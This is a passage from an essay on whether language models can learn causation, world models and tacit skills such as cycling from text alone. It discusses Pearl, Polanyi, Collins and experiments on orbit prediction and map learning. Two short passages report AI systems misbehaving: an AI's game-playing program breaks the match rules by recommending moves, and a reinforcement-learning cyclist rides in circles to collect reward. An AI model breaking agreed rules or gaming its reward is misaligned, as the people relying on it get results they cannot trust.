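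### Credit for using an engine

The Kaggle tournament barred chess engines, but a language model with access to a computer could run one. If it passed every position to Stockfish and played the engine's moves, the combination would beat any human. This would show that the model can identify Stockfish as a tool and operate it, but a few lines of ordinary code could relay the positions and moves.

Writing an engine is more impressive. Alpha-beta search with piece values like Shannon's takes only a few pages of code, which current models can easily write. A model that wrote a strong engine would show skill at programming. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu likewise earned credit for building Deep Blue, though its win did not make them grandmasters. In Chollet's view, the general intelligence behind a chess program belongs to whoever made it, which here would partly be the model.

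If a language model wrote a chess engine that plays better than any person, someone who thinks text is enough for general intelligence could fairly cite it as evidence, since the model would have learned from text how to build the engine. But the engine's strength would still come from search, and perhaps from millions of practice games, rather than from reading. The model might also be following methods that people had already published.

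Whether tools should count depends on what we want to know. An employer who needs a job done has no reason to exclude them, and neither does someone who defines general intelligence by results. But to find out what a network has learned from text, we have to test it without a chess engine.

When a model plays with the help of a tool, it can be hard to separate the model's skill from the tool's. Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026) describes a match at the video game Mortal Kombat II between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than any from OpenAI on the November chess list. Each model wrote a program to help it play. The rules allowed the program to report facts and press the buttons, but only the model could choose the moves. Claude's program broke this rule by recommending a specific combination of moves, and the organiser restarted the final. In chess, a list of legal moves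 would count as a report of facts, but working out which moves are legal is part of playing the game.

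## Correlation and cause: the planetary orbits experiment

The rules of chess determine what every move will do. Outside board games, people usually have to find out what their actions cause, and critics of language models argue that nobody can learn this from correlations alone. The basic reason, according to Fjelland, is that correlation is symmetrical and causation is not. If A is correlated with B, then B is correlated with A, but if C causes E, E does not cause C. Two things can also rise together without either affecting the other, as Fjelland's age and the price of petrol have.

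Predictions based on correlation can work well until circumstances change. Google once estimated the spread of flu from people's searches, but in 2013 its program estimated twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the US health authorities reported. Fjelland writes that the program had probably become partly a winter detector.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, sorts questions into three levels. The first is association, or what we can expect after observing something. The second is intervention, or what would happen if somebody did something. The third is counterfactuals, or what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. In Pearl's notation, P(Y|X) is the probability of Y in cases where X occurs, and P(Y|do(X)) is the probability of Y if somebody makes X happen.

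Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, half of them mildly and half seriously, and doctors give a drug mostly to the seriously ill.

| Patients | Took the drug | Of these, recovered | Did not take it | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Seriously ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| All | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The drug helped both mildly and seriously ill patients, yet P(recovery|drug) is 50%, compared with 70% for patients who went without it. The drug looks harmful in these totals because most of the people who took it were seriously ill. If doctors gave it to everyone, 90% of the mildly ill half and 40% of the seriously ill half would recover, so P(recovery|do(drug)) is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 65%. If they gave it to nobody, 55% would recover.

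This calculation used only observed figures, so observation can sometimes reveal a cause. But the calculation also assumed that the patients were seriously ill before they took the drug, which the table doesn't show. Suppose instead that all 1,000 patients started out alike, that doctors chose at random who got the drug, and that the drug itself made many of them seriously ill. The table could contain the same numbers, yet the drug would lower the chance of recovery from 70% to 50%. Nobody could tell which account was true from the table alone.

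Even a perfect experiment may not answer a counterfactual question, such as whether a seriously ill patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. In the first account, 40% of seriously ill patients recover with the drug and 30% without it. If 30% recover either way and the drug saves another 10%, the chance that this patient would have recovered anyway is 75%. If the drug instead saves 40% and prevents a different 30% from recovering, the chance is zero. An experiment would produce the same recovery rates in both cases.

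Pearl concludes that a program stays at the level of association if it optimises some property of its data "while making no reference to the world outside the data". Next-token prediction seems to fit that description.

### Does a learner have to intervene?

Fjelland makes a stronger claim, that computers cannot handle causes because they cannot intervene in the world. He adopts a test from *The Book of Why* (2018), by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a machine must answer causal questions as easily as a three-year-old. Pearl and Mackenzie think computers fail this "mini-Turing test" because they have no model of reality. Fjelland replies that people have no model of reality either, only models of simplified parts of it, and again attributes the failure to computers' lack of a body.

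Fjelland's own examples support a weaker conclusion. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, the physician John Snow compared households that got their water from different companies. The death rate was 315 per 10,000 households for a company that drew water from a polluted part of the Thames, and 37 for another. Snow later intervened by closing a contaminated pump, but he had already found strong evidence without intervening. Researchers likewise linked smoking to lung cancer without making anyone smoke. And a medical student can learn what caused the cholera just by reading about Snow.

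Newton worked out the force that governs the planets' orbits without being able to move a planet, though he had a lifetime's experience of pushing and dropping things on Earth.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* describes an experiment on whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. Johannes Kepler had discovered that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions accurately. Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun:

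F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. We can also use Newton's laws, but not Kepler's ellipses, to predict the effects of an intervention. For example, if half of a star's mass suddenly vanished, a planet on a circular orbit would be moving just fast enough to escape.

The researchers simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They turned each coordinate into a token by dividing its range into 7,000 bins. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming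 the planet would stay where it was.

Next, they trained the network further to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. If the network had already learned Newtonian mechanics, a few examples should have been enough, but its predictions for the remaining points were poor. The researchers then trained the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's predictions gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. Another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

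Symbolic regression usually returns some formula even when the predictions follow no law, so the network may not have been using any of these formulas. The researchers also gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. This shows that the procedure can find the law, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because the network had to infer those quantities and a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star.

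The researchers partly dealt with this problem by giving the network two true forces from every test system, so that it only had to work out how force changes with distance. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the regression still gave a wrong formula, m₁/eʳ.

The researchers also ran a test that did not depend on the force law. They fine-tuned the network on a hundred small data sets of made-up quantities, each calculated from the masses, positions and velocities. The network often made similar predictions for systems in very different states, and different predictions for systems in nearly the same state.

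Training on prediction can still help with new tasks. In the same paper, an Othello network previously trained on game records learned to identify which colour had more discs on the board with 95.6% accuracy. A network without that earlier training reached 75.4%, so the first had evidently learned something reusable.

### Kepler's ellipses inside the network

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the bins used for coordinates. When training starts, the network has no information that bins 3,500 and 3,501 are adjacent. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear estimate of a coordinate from the network's representation of its bin had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. A network can hardly calculate the force between two bodies without an accurate estimate of the distance between them.

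Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which made the networks better at recovering from their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a network could use. Over a short interval, Newton's laws require only two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time interval)²

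The researchers then used linear probes, as in the Othello experiments, to look for the force and the shape of the ellipse inside the networks.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue it, much as Kepler would have. Its predictions were better than the two-position network's, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training only for accuracy therefore did not favor Newton's method.

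The two-position result is weaker evidence that a network can discover Newton's laws for itself. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew Newtonian mechanics, and a network with so little information can hardly predict well without calculating the acceleration. Every orbit in their data had the same central mass, so the network never had to learn how mass affects force. Unlike the original experiment, the probes did not test whether the network could use the force for a new task.

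### Good directions and a bad map

Three of the same researchers had earlier found a similar gap between prediction and understanding in a network that gave directions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route listed the start, the destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "south-west", but not the intersections in between. When one network trained on shortest routes was given new pairs of places, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

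To test whether the network had a coherent map, the researchers compared different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. Any moves that are legal after one route are also legal after the other, so a network with a coherent map would treat the two alike. The network scored 0.10 on this test, where a true map would score 1. A network trained on random walks through the streets scored 0.50.

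The shortest-route network was also much less reliable after detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of its moves with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74% of the time when they replaced three quarters of its moves.

A shortest route contains almost no information about what happens when a driver turns the wrong way. The turns in a random walk are random, much like the treatments in a randomized experiment, so the training data include the results of turns that no sensible driver would take. The random-walk network was also larger and had about thirty times as many routes to learn from. But network size and the amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because an equally large network trained on 31 million slightly varied shortest routes did no better than the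 smaller shortest-route network. Othello-GPT also learned the rules much better from random games than from championship games.

Vafa and colleagues then drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. It included streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so isolated mistakes could not explain the errors in the network's map.

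In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found that the random-walk network contained a good map after all. They could identify the taxi's position from the network's activations with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the activations to represent the taxi at a different intersection, one step from its destination. The network then chose the correct move from the new position in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when the edit used a random intersection.

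According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network's mistakes come mainly from losing track of which intersection the taxi has reached. Its representations of thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the right one is weak, the signal for another can override it. This happens most when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after each move, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. On their version of the detour test, success rose only from 63% to 72%.

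The design of the network matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that networks with more layers did much better on the taxi data.

But Beckmann and colleagues' defence doesn't apply to the network trained on shortest routes. By the same standard, they could identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activations. It gave nearly perfect directions without a good map, which supports the critics' claim that accurate prediction doesn't prove understanding. The random-walk network, however, suggests that a map reconstructed from a network's mistakes may be much worse than the one inside it. The strange force formulas may be misleading in the same way.

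### Learning from other people's experiments

Unlike a list of planetary positions, ordinary writing contains many reports of interventions. Scientists report what happened when they changed the temperature, and programmers write that a crash stopped when they removed line 12. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that such data are still interventional even if the reader did not carry out the experiment. Pearl's objection applies fully only to a learner whose data contain no interventions.

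Lampinen and colleagues also asked whether a network could learn to experiment just by studying experiments. They created small systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links each time. An expert program first set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then chose the intervention that would raise a target variable the most. A network learned to imitate the expert from records of its actions, without acting itself.

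In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act in new systems where E depended most strongly on D. It had to discover this link through its own experiments and use it to raise E. The network got close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than choices based on correlations or on simple rules, such as repeating the action that had produced the highest value. In a harder version with ten variables, it learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when the cue marked a new combination.

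They ran a related test on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained only to predict text. The objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features secretly determined which object earned a reward. Chinchilla could change an object's features and see whether choosing it earned the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the reward depended on one of two features, while in the test it depended on the third. Chinchilla could find the right object only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

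These experiments are good evidence that passive training can teach a strategy for finding causes, but the tasks were very simple. Trying every variable once works with five variables but would be impractical with thousands. The first network learned from flawless demonstrations, whereas real writing mixes careful experiments with rumour and wishful thinking. Chinchilla chose from a short list of actions, and the researchers had selected the worked examples that gave the best results on the two familiar features.

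The network also had to intervene during the test, and follow-up experiments showed that watching was not enough. So Lampinen and colleagues' results support Fjelland's view that intervention matters, but not his view that the need for it prevents computers from learning about causes. A language model connected to a computer can do an experiment without a body by changing a line of code, running the program again and checking whether the error has gone. To test a drug or a bridge, it would need a robot or a person to act for it.

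### Recalling a cause and working one out

A model that says smoking causes lung cancer may simply have learned this from its training text. Moritz Willig and colleagues, whom Lampinen and colleagues cite, argue that language models only "recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". To test this, researchers need cases whose answers are not in the training text. The drug table above would be a doubtful test, because statistics textbooks often discuss the same puzzle, called Simpson's paradox, and a model might recognise it.

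*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* includes a small test of this kind on three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, a model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict its size at the others. The prompt included the fact that the planet was orbiting the sun, but labelled the forces "outcomes".

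Anyone who guessed that the outcomes were gravitational forces could have solved the problem with a calculator. In the example the researchers printed, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) at one point, the sun is at (0, 0), and the outcome is 0.00002908. The squared distance is 26.06² + 7.01², or about 728.3. The masses stay the same, so the outcome times the squared distance is always about 0.02118. At the last position, (−20.28, −15.66), the squared distance is about 656.5, which gives an outcome of about 0.0000323.

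Most of the models' predictions were poor. All three could almost certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, but they seem either not to have recognised that it applied or to have been unable to apply it correctly 450 times in a row. However, five solar systems are a small sample, and models have become much better at mathematics since 2025, so the result may not hold for 2026 models. Chinchilla, a much weaker model, had found an unfamiliar cause when its prompt included worked examples with explanations, so success on such tests evidently depends on how much the prompt helps as well as on the model.

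In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Melanie Mitchell argues that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition, and suggests adapting methods psychologists use with babies and animals. She describes Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic. Hans was responding to his questioners' small, unintended movements, and failed when they did not know the answer. Researchers could test a language model similarly by keeping the wording of a problem familiar while reversing what causes what. A model that relied on recall would give the familiar answer, which would now be wrong. Recall is also less useful in games such as those in ARC-AGI-3, where a player has to discover the rules by acting.

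## Riding a bicycle and other knowledge people cannot state

Researchers can put a question about causes and its answer into words, but critics of learning from text prefer an example that is harder to state. Nearly everyone who can ride a bicycle learned by practising, and few riders can say how they stay up. The example comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out a rule that cyclists follow without knowing it, and argued that telling them the rule would not make them better riders. He also observed that swimmers float partly because they never quite empty their lungs, though very few of them know it.

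### Polanyi's rule

A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars left. The bicycle then curves left, which brings the wheels back under the rider. Polanyi's rule relates the sharpness of the curve to the speed and the angle of lean.

Suppose a cyclist rides round a bend of radius R at a steady speed v, leaning inward at an angle θ from the vertical. Call the combined mass of rider and bicycle m, and the distance from the ground to their centre of mass, measured along the frame, h. Gravity tips the bicycle further over with a torque (turning force) of m × g × h × sin θ, where g is 9.81 m/s². From the rider's point of view, centrifugal force pushes the other way with a torque of m × (v²/R) × h × cos θ. In a steady turn these torques are equal, so the mass and the height cancel:

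tan θ = v² / (gR)

The curvature of the path, 1/R, is therefore

1/R = g × tan θ / v²

A bicycle leaning at 5 degrees follows a curve with a radius of about 29 metres at 5 m/s (18 km/h), and about a quarter of that, 7 metres, at half the speed. If the wheels are a metre apart, the front wheel has to turn about 2 degrees at the higher speed and about 8 degrees at the lower one, which is why slow cyclists wobble.

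For small angles, tan θ is nearly proportional to θ, so *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the radius as proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. *Bicycle stability in no-hands riding*, a letter by Wertheim (2007), uses a sine where the exact formula has a tangent, but at 5 degrees the two differ by less than half a percent.

### Why knowing the formula does not help

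A bicycle falls too quickly for anyone to use the formula. If the centre of mass is a metre above the ground and the rider does nothing, a small lean doubles in about 0.4 seconds. In that time the rider would have to estimate the speed and the lean, do the calculation and turn the handlebars by the right amount.

The formula is also incomplete. It describes a turn in which the torques cancel, so a cyclist who followed it exactly would keep riding in a circle, still leaning at 5 degrees. To straighten up, she has to steer a little more sharply than the formula requires and then ease off. The formula doesn't specify how much more sharply or for how long.

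Polanyi concluded that such knowledge is "ineffectual, unless known tacitly". He gave the example of people wearing spectacles that swap left and right. They know they only have to swap everything back, yet they are helpless for days. Then they learn to see properly without knowing how. He still thought written instructions had some use. Someone who has memorised a driving manual can try to follow it at the wheel, and with practice the text fades to the back of their mind as they become skilled.

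Polanyi left open the possibility that someone could find out how cyclists balance. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he accepts that studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill and that this may help with training. But the learner must still discover the knack of combining them, and an expert who concentrates on the separate movements performs worse.

### The bicycle that should have fallen over

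Even specialists were wrong about what keeps a bicycle up. Many bicycles can balance without a rider if they roll fast enough, because they automatically steer toward the side they are falling to. The usual explanation for this steering was that the spinning front wheel acts as a gyroscope, or that the wheel touches the ground slightly behind the steering axis and trails like the caster on a shopping trolley.

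Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011), in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, describe a bicycle they built to have neither effect. Extra wheels spinning backwards cancelled the gyroscopic effect, and the front wheel touched the ground 4 millimetres ahead of the steering axis, which removed the caster effect. The bicycle still recovered from a sideways knock when rolling faster than 2.3 m/s. The weight of its front part was low and far forward. The front part tended to fall faster than the rest, just as a short pencil standing on end falls faster than a broomstick, and this turned the front wheel in the direction of the fall.

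But steering into a fall does not guarantee stability, and the researchers found no simple physical explanation of why the bicycle steers by the right amount at the right time. They could only show by calculation that its wobbles die away. They write that how people balance a bicycle is "an open question".

### Dreyfus and the limits of rules

Hubert Dreyfus used tacit knowledge as an argument against AI. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him as a consultant in 1964, and the next year he submitted a report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. The leaders of RAND's AI project called it nonsense and opposed publishing it. According to Fjelland, the report later became the most requested in RAND's history. Dreyfus expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

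He was criticizing programs that followed rules written by people, since programmers cannot write down tacit knowledge. He and his brother Stuart later described how people learning a skill begin by following explicit rules, but mostly see what to do once they are experts. When experts try to explain what they do, they usually give rules like a beginner's, so an expert system built from their explanations will perform worse than they do.

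This was a good argument against expert systems, at least outside fields such as law, where much of the knowledge is already written down. It does not show that a machine must fail at the task itself. A grandmaster's feel for a position is tacit too, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov without it. Neural networks also learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. Fjelland compares how they learn to recognise cats with how people do. Hardly anyone could list everything that distinguishes a cat from a dog, but both people and networks can learn the difference from enough pictures. This is why he concedes that AlphaGo handled a kind of tacit knowledge.

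In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), a new edition of his book, Dreyfus argued that a neural network would generalise from its examples as people do only if it shared their needs, their emotions and something like their bodies. He was right that networks can generalise in surprising ways. One learned to recognise pictures of horses by a watermark that happened to be on all the horse pictures in its data. But the chess argument does not require a machine to generalise as people do.

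The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati thinks AI has since come to rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. His essay *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (2021) complains that researchers now make systems learn from data even what people could easily tell them. Such systems are hard to instruct and cannot readily explain their decisions. The chess networks that had to learn how to answer a check without being told the rule illustrate the problem. Kambhampati's complaint undermines the idea that tacit knowledge is the one thing machines cannot have, because in his view it had become nearly the only kind they were given.

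### Denning's representation problem

The computer scientist Peter Denning revived the older argument in *Turing's Mistake* (2026). According to the publisher's announcement, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, he lists five areas of tacit knowledge that "elude machine learning":

- common sense
- everyday interactions with other people and the environment
- feelings and perceptions
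- skilled performance
- social and historical culture

Denning's evidence on common sense is Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in the 1980s to write down everyday facts for computers. After 40 years it had 25 million entries, but these still did not give expert systems enough background to be experts. For skilled performance, Denning gives the example of a virtuoso violinist, who cannot tell a pupil how to play beautifully.

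Denning sees a "representation problem" behind all five areas. A computer can work only with data and instructions that somebody has encoded in a physical form, and tacit knowledge is hard to encode. He argues that language models handle words, but that words only represent meanings, which depend on tacit knowledge.

The argument confuses two meanings of "encode". Nobody can write down everything a cyclist knows in sentences, but the cyclist's brain must store the skill in some physical form, and a neural network that learns to balance stores it in its adjustable numbers. Denning himself expects neural networks to develop tacit knowledge that people cannot read. If they do, a machine can acquire knowledge that nobody has put into words. Cyc is evidence that people cannot supply common sense one sentence at a time, but it doesn't show whether a machine can learn it from examples.

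Denning also says that a robot that imitated a violinist would not grasp how the music feels to the player or the audience. That may be true, but it is a claim about experience. A definition of general intelligence based on results would only require the robot to play well.

### Collins on bodies and societies

The sociologist Harry Collins thinks the bicycle is the wrong example to worry about. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he separates three kinds of knowledge that Polanyi's term covered.

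Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if somebody made the effort. They may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that others need it. In the 1970s Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded from published articles alone, and all the successful ones had been in contact with someone who already had a working laser. The articles left out, for example, the fact that a certain wire had to be short.

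Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge of how to do something with our bodies that we cannot describe, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Collins attributes this to the limits of human bodies and brains. If we thought much faster, or if bicycles fell much more slowly, we could balance by following instructions, as we do when we assemble furniture. He imagines riding on a small asteroid. If its gravity were a ten-thousandth of the Earth's, a lean that doubles in 0.4 seconds on Earth would take about 40 seconds to double, which is long enough for the rider to do some arithmetic. A computer could balance this way on Earth, because it can do the calculation thousands of times before the bicycle noticeably moves.

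Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in one. Besides balancing, a cyclist in traffic has to judge whether a driver has seen her, when it is acceptable to push in and what a wave of the hand means. These conventions differ between cities and change over time. Collins regards this as the hard case for machines, because he thinks nobody knows how to make a machine a member of society.

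Language models complicate his position because they learn from an enormous record of what people write to each other. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, Collins (2024) acknowledges startling improvements in how machines handle language, and thinks they might keep up with changing knowledge by learning from the internet. But he denies that this is the same as growing up among people. He argues that the models lack a moral compass, and so produce fabrications as fluently as facts. He allows that future systems able to understand speech and recognise objects might acquire something equivalent to an upbringing.

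The fabrications are weak evidence for his diagnosis, since plenty of people with a normal upbringing also lie. Training on prediction could also explain the fabrications, because a false statement in the right style may be a very probable continuation.

Collins has a stronger argument about knowledge that circulates mainly in conversation. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, compare how language models gather data with how scientists build knowledge. Collins spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves. One of his cases is a 1996 paper in which Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, claimed to have found signals. It looked like any other physics paper to an outsider, but specialists ignored it because they had long since stopped believing Weber's results. They had no need to publish a refutation, since everyone whose opinion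 mattered to them already knew this, so someone who read only the journals might not learn that the sp­ecialists had dismissed the paper.

A model trained on the journals could easily treat the claims in Weber's paper as true. It might also detect that hardly anyone cited the paper, much as Chess-GPT estimated player ratings that its data did not include.

### Is the skill missing from text?

Text contains a great deal about bicycles, including Polanyi's formula and engineers' equations of motion, one version of which uses 25 measurements of a bicycle's shape and weight. It also contains facts that would surprise most cyclists. To turn right, for example, a rider first steers briefly left, which makes the bicycle lean right. Millions of people have done this without noticing, though the engineer William Rankine described it in 1869.

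But reading all of this would not enable a person to ride, because she would still lack the right muscle responses. Those depend on her own weight, reflexes and bicycle, which no book describes.

A machine can make better use of the theory. Kooijman and colleagues write in the supplement to their paper that, with the known principles, steering and balancing a bicycle is "in principle, easy". A language model that has learned these principles from text could write a program that reads a lean sensor and turns the handlebars, just as it could write a chess engine. Someone would still have to measure the particular bicycle and adjust the program by trying it out. Text could provide the method of balancing but not the final adjustments, and the program would ride the bicycle, not the language model.

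### Machines that ride

The best-known early program to learn cycling used no text. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, describes a simulated rider that received readings of the bicycle's lean and handlebar position. The rider could turn the handlebars and shift its weight, and it received a penalty when it fell. It learned to stay up by trial and error.

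Randløv and Alstrøm then wanted it to ride to a goal. At first they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. It had learned to balance, but instead of riding to the goal it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap.

Robots have since ridden real bicycles. In 2011 the Japanese roboticist Masahiko Yamaguchi demonstrated a small humanoid that pedalled and steered a miniature bicycle. It measured its lean with a sensor and turned the handlebars according to a feedback rule he had programmed. In this case an explicit rule was enough, because the robot could apply it quickly.

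More recently, the Robotics and AI Institute in Massachusetts built the Ultra Mobility Vehicle, a two-wheeled robot that rides like a bicycle and can hop and jump onto a table. It learned by reinforcement learning in simulation, and its developers then transferred the learned skills to the physical machine. Such simulators rely on equations that people wrote down, so written physics contributed to the skill, but the robot got its practice in the simulator.

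These machines show that a computer can have a skill that people cannot put into words, but not that it can learn such a skill from text. Yamaguchi's robot got its rule from a programmer, and the others learned from rewards, as AlphaZero did. The machines are also narrow systems. They can stay upright, which Collins considers the easy part of cycling, but negotiating traffic with human drivers is a separate problem.

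### Budding and another meaning of "tacit"

Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can have tacit knowledge. She uses the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 definition, under which a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a structure inside it corresponds to the rule and guides its behaviour, but the rule is not written out anywhere in the system.

A network that answers "Paris" whenever a sentence asks where the Eiffel Tower is might have memorised a separate answer for each wording, or it might use a single internal mechanism for all of them. Only a shared mechanism counts as tacit knowledge. Davies set three conditions for it: the inputs and outputs must mean something, inputs with related meanings must go through the same mechanism inside the network, and those inputs must share some property that causes the network to process them alike.

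Davies thought neural networks failed the last condition. A network represents "coffee" by slightly different numbers in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so no single property marks every mention of it. Budding replies that the representations need only be similar. Language models turn each word into a long list of numbers. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, and she thinks this similarity is enough for the same mechanism to process them.

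Her main evidence comes from experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who looked for where a language model stores a fact. They disrupted the model's activations until it gave the wrong answer, then restored them a few at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. They then edited the part they had identified so that the model would place the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The change carried over to other wordings. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model described passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. If the model had memorised each sentence separately, editing one should not have changed the others.

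The same reasoning supported the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board internally, and it is a good reason to think that some facts in a language model have a common cause. Budding calls the evidence preliminary and leaves aside the dispute over whether such a structure counts as knowledge.

Her conclusion doesn't answer the bicycle objection, because Davies and Polanyi mean different things by "tacit". Polanyi's cyclist knows something she cannot put into words. A language model can produce a sentence that correctly states where the Eiffel Tower is, and its knowledge is tacit only in the sense that an engineer cannot simply read it off the network's numbers. A model could therefore have a lot of tacit knowledge in Davies's sense without having any of the kind that cyclists have.

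### Putting experts' unstated rules into words

Cho, Funk and colleagues address Polanyi's sense more directly in an October 2026 draft, *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They asked whether a model could work out what maths tutors had trouble explaining from how the tutors respond when a child makes a mistake.

Interviews with four expert tutors in earlier research had produced a three-step guide to responding to pupils. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 written exchanges between tutors and pupils, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. They then tested the resulting guide and the earlier one on new exchanges. GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring, and, in the first test, for sounding human.

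In that first test, GPT-4o wrote the replies. Those based on its own guide scored 0.25 points higher than those based on the experts' guide, and 0.68 points higher than replies the experts wrote themselves. In the second test, people who had never tutored maths wrote the replies after reading one of the guides or none.

| Guidance for the novices | Average score compared with experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 lower |
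| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 lower |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without the exchanges | 0.48 lower |
| GPT-4o's guide, based on the exchanges | 0.09 higher |

The guide based on the exchanges outperformed the experts' guide by too much to attribute to chance, with 85 to 99 people in each group. GPT-4o needed the exchanges to achieve this advantage, which suggests it learned something from the experts' behaviour.

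The title nevertheless overstates the results. The novices' advantage was clear only for caring, and the difference in usefulness could easily have been chance. GPT-4o's guide told tutors to acknowledge the pupil's effort and finish with encouragement, so novices who followed it would naturally score well for caring. The experts' guide listed encouragement as only one option among many.

GPT-4o may also have given too high a score to replies like its own. Even with no guide, its replies in the first test scored almost as high as the experts', although the example the researchers print just gives the pupil the answer. The researchers reduced this worry by comparing GPT-4o's scores with those of experienced tutors on a sample of 40 exchanges and by repeating the analysis with other models as judges. But a guide can improve people's replies without describing how experts think. Since GPT-4o's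 replies based on its guide outscored the experts, the guide may describe what earns a high score better than it describes the experts' reasoning.

Still, the study is a counterexample to the view that whatever experts cannot explain must be missing from text. A model can learn about a tutor's skill by reading her replies to a pupil, because the skill shows up in what she writes. Nobody writes down the small movements of the handlebars that show a cyclist's skill. Researchers have fitted bicycles with sensors that log lean and steering during ordinary riding, but a model trained on those recordings would no longer be learning from text alone.

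### Does general intelligence require riding a bicycle?

No sensible test of general intelligence could require riding a bicycle. Isaac Newton never rode one, because nobody had invented it yet, and many intelligent people today cannot ride because they never learned or have a disability. Even under a standard that covers most human professions, cycling would matter mainly for couriers.

A critic can answer that Newton could have learned to ride. If general intelligence is the ability to learn across a wide range of tasks, then a person who cannot yet ride has something that a finished chess engine lacks. This objection is better than the original because it concerns how a system acquires skills. A child usually learns to cycle after relatively few falls and can apply some of that skill to riding a scooter. Reinforcement learning programs usually need far more attempts, and Randløv and Alstrøm's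 rider had no other task to transfer its skill to. The child does much better by Chollet's standard, which rewards efficient learning.

Learning to ride also requires something to practise on. A person paralysed from birth has little chance to acquire bodily skills like riding, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence. It is therefore hard to argue that any specific physical skill is essential to thinking.

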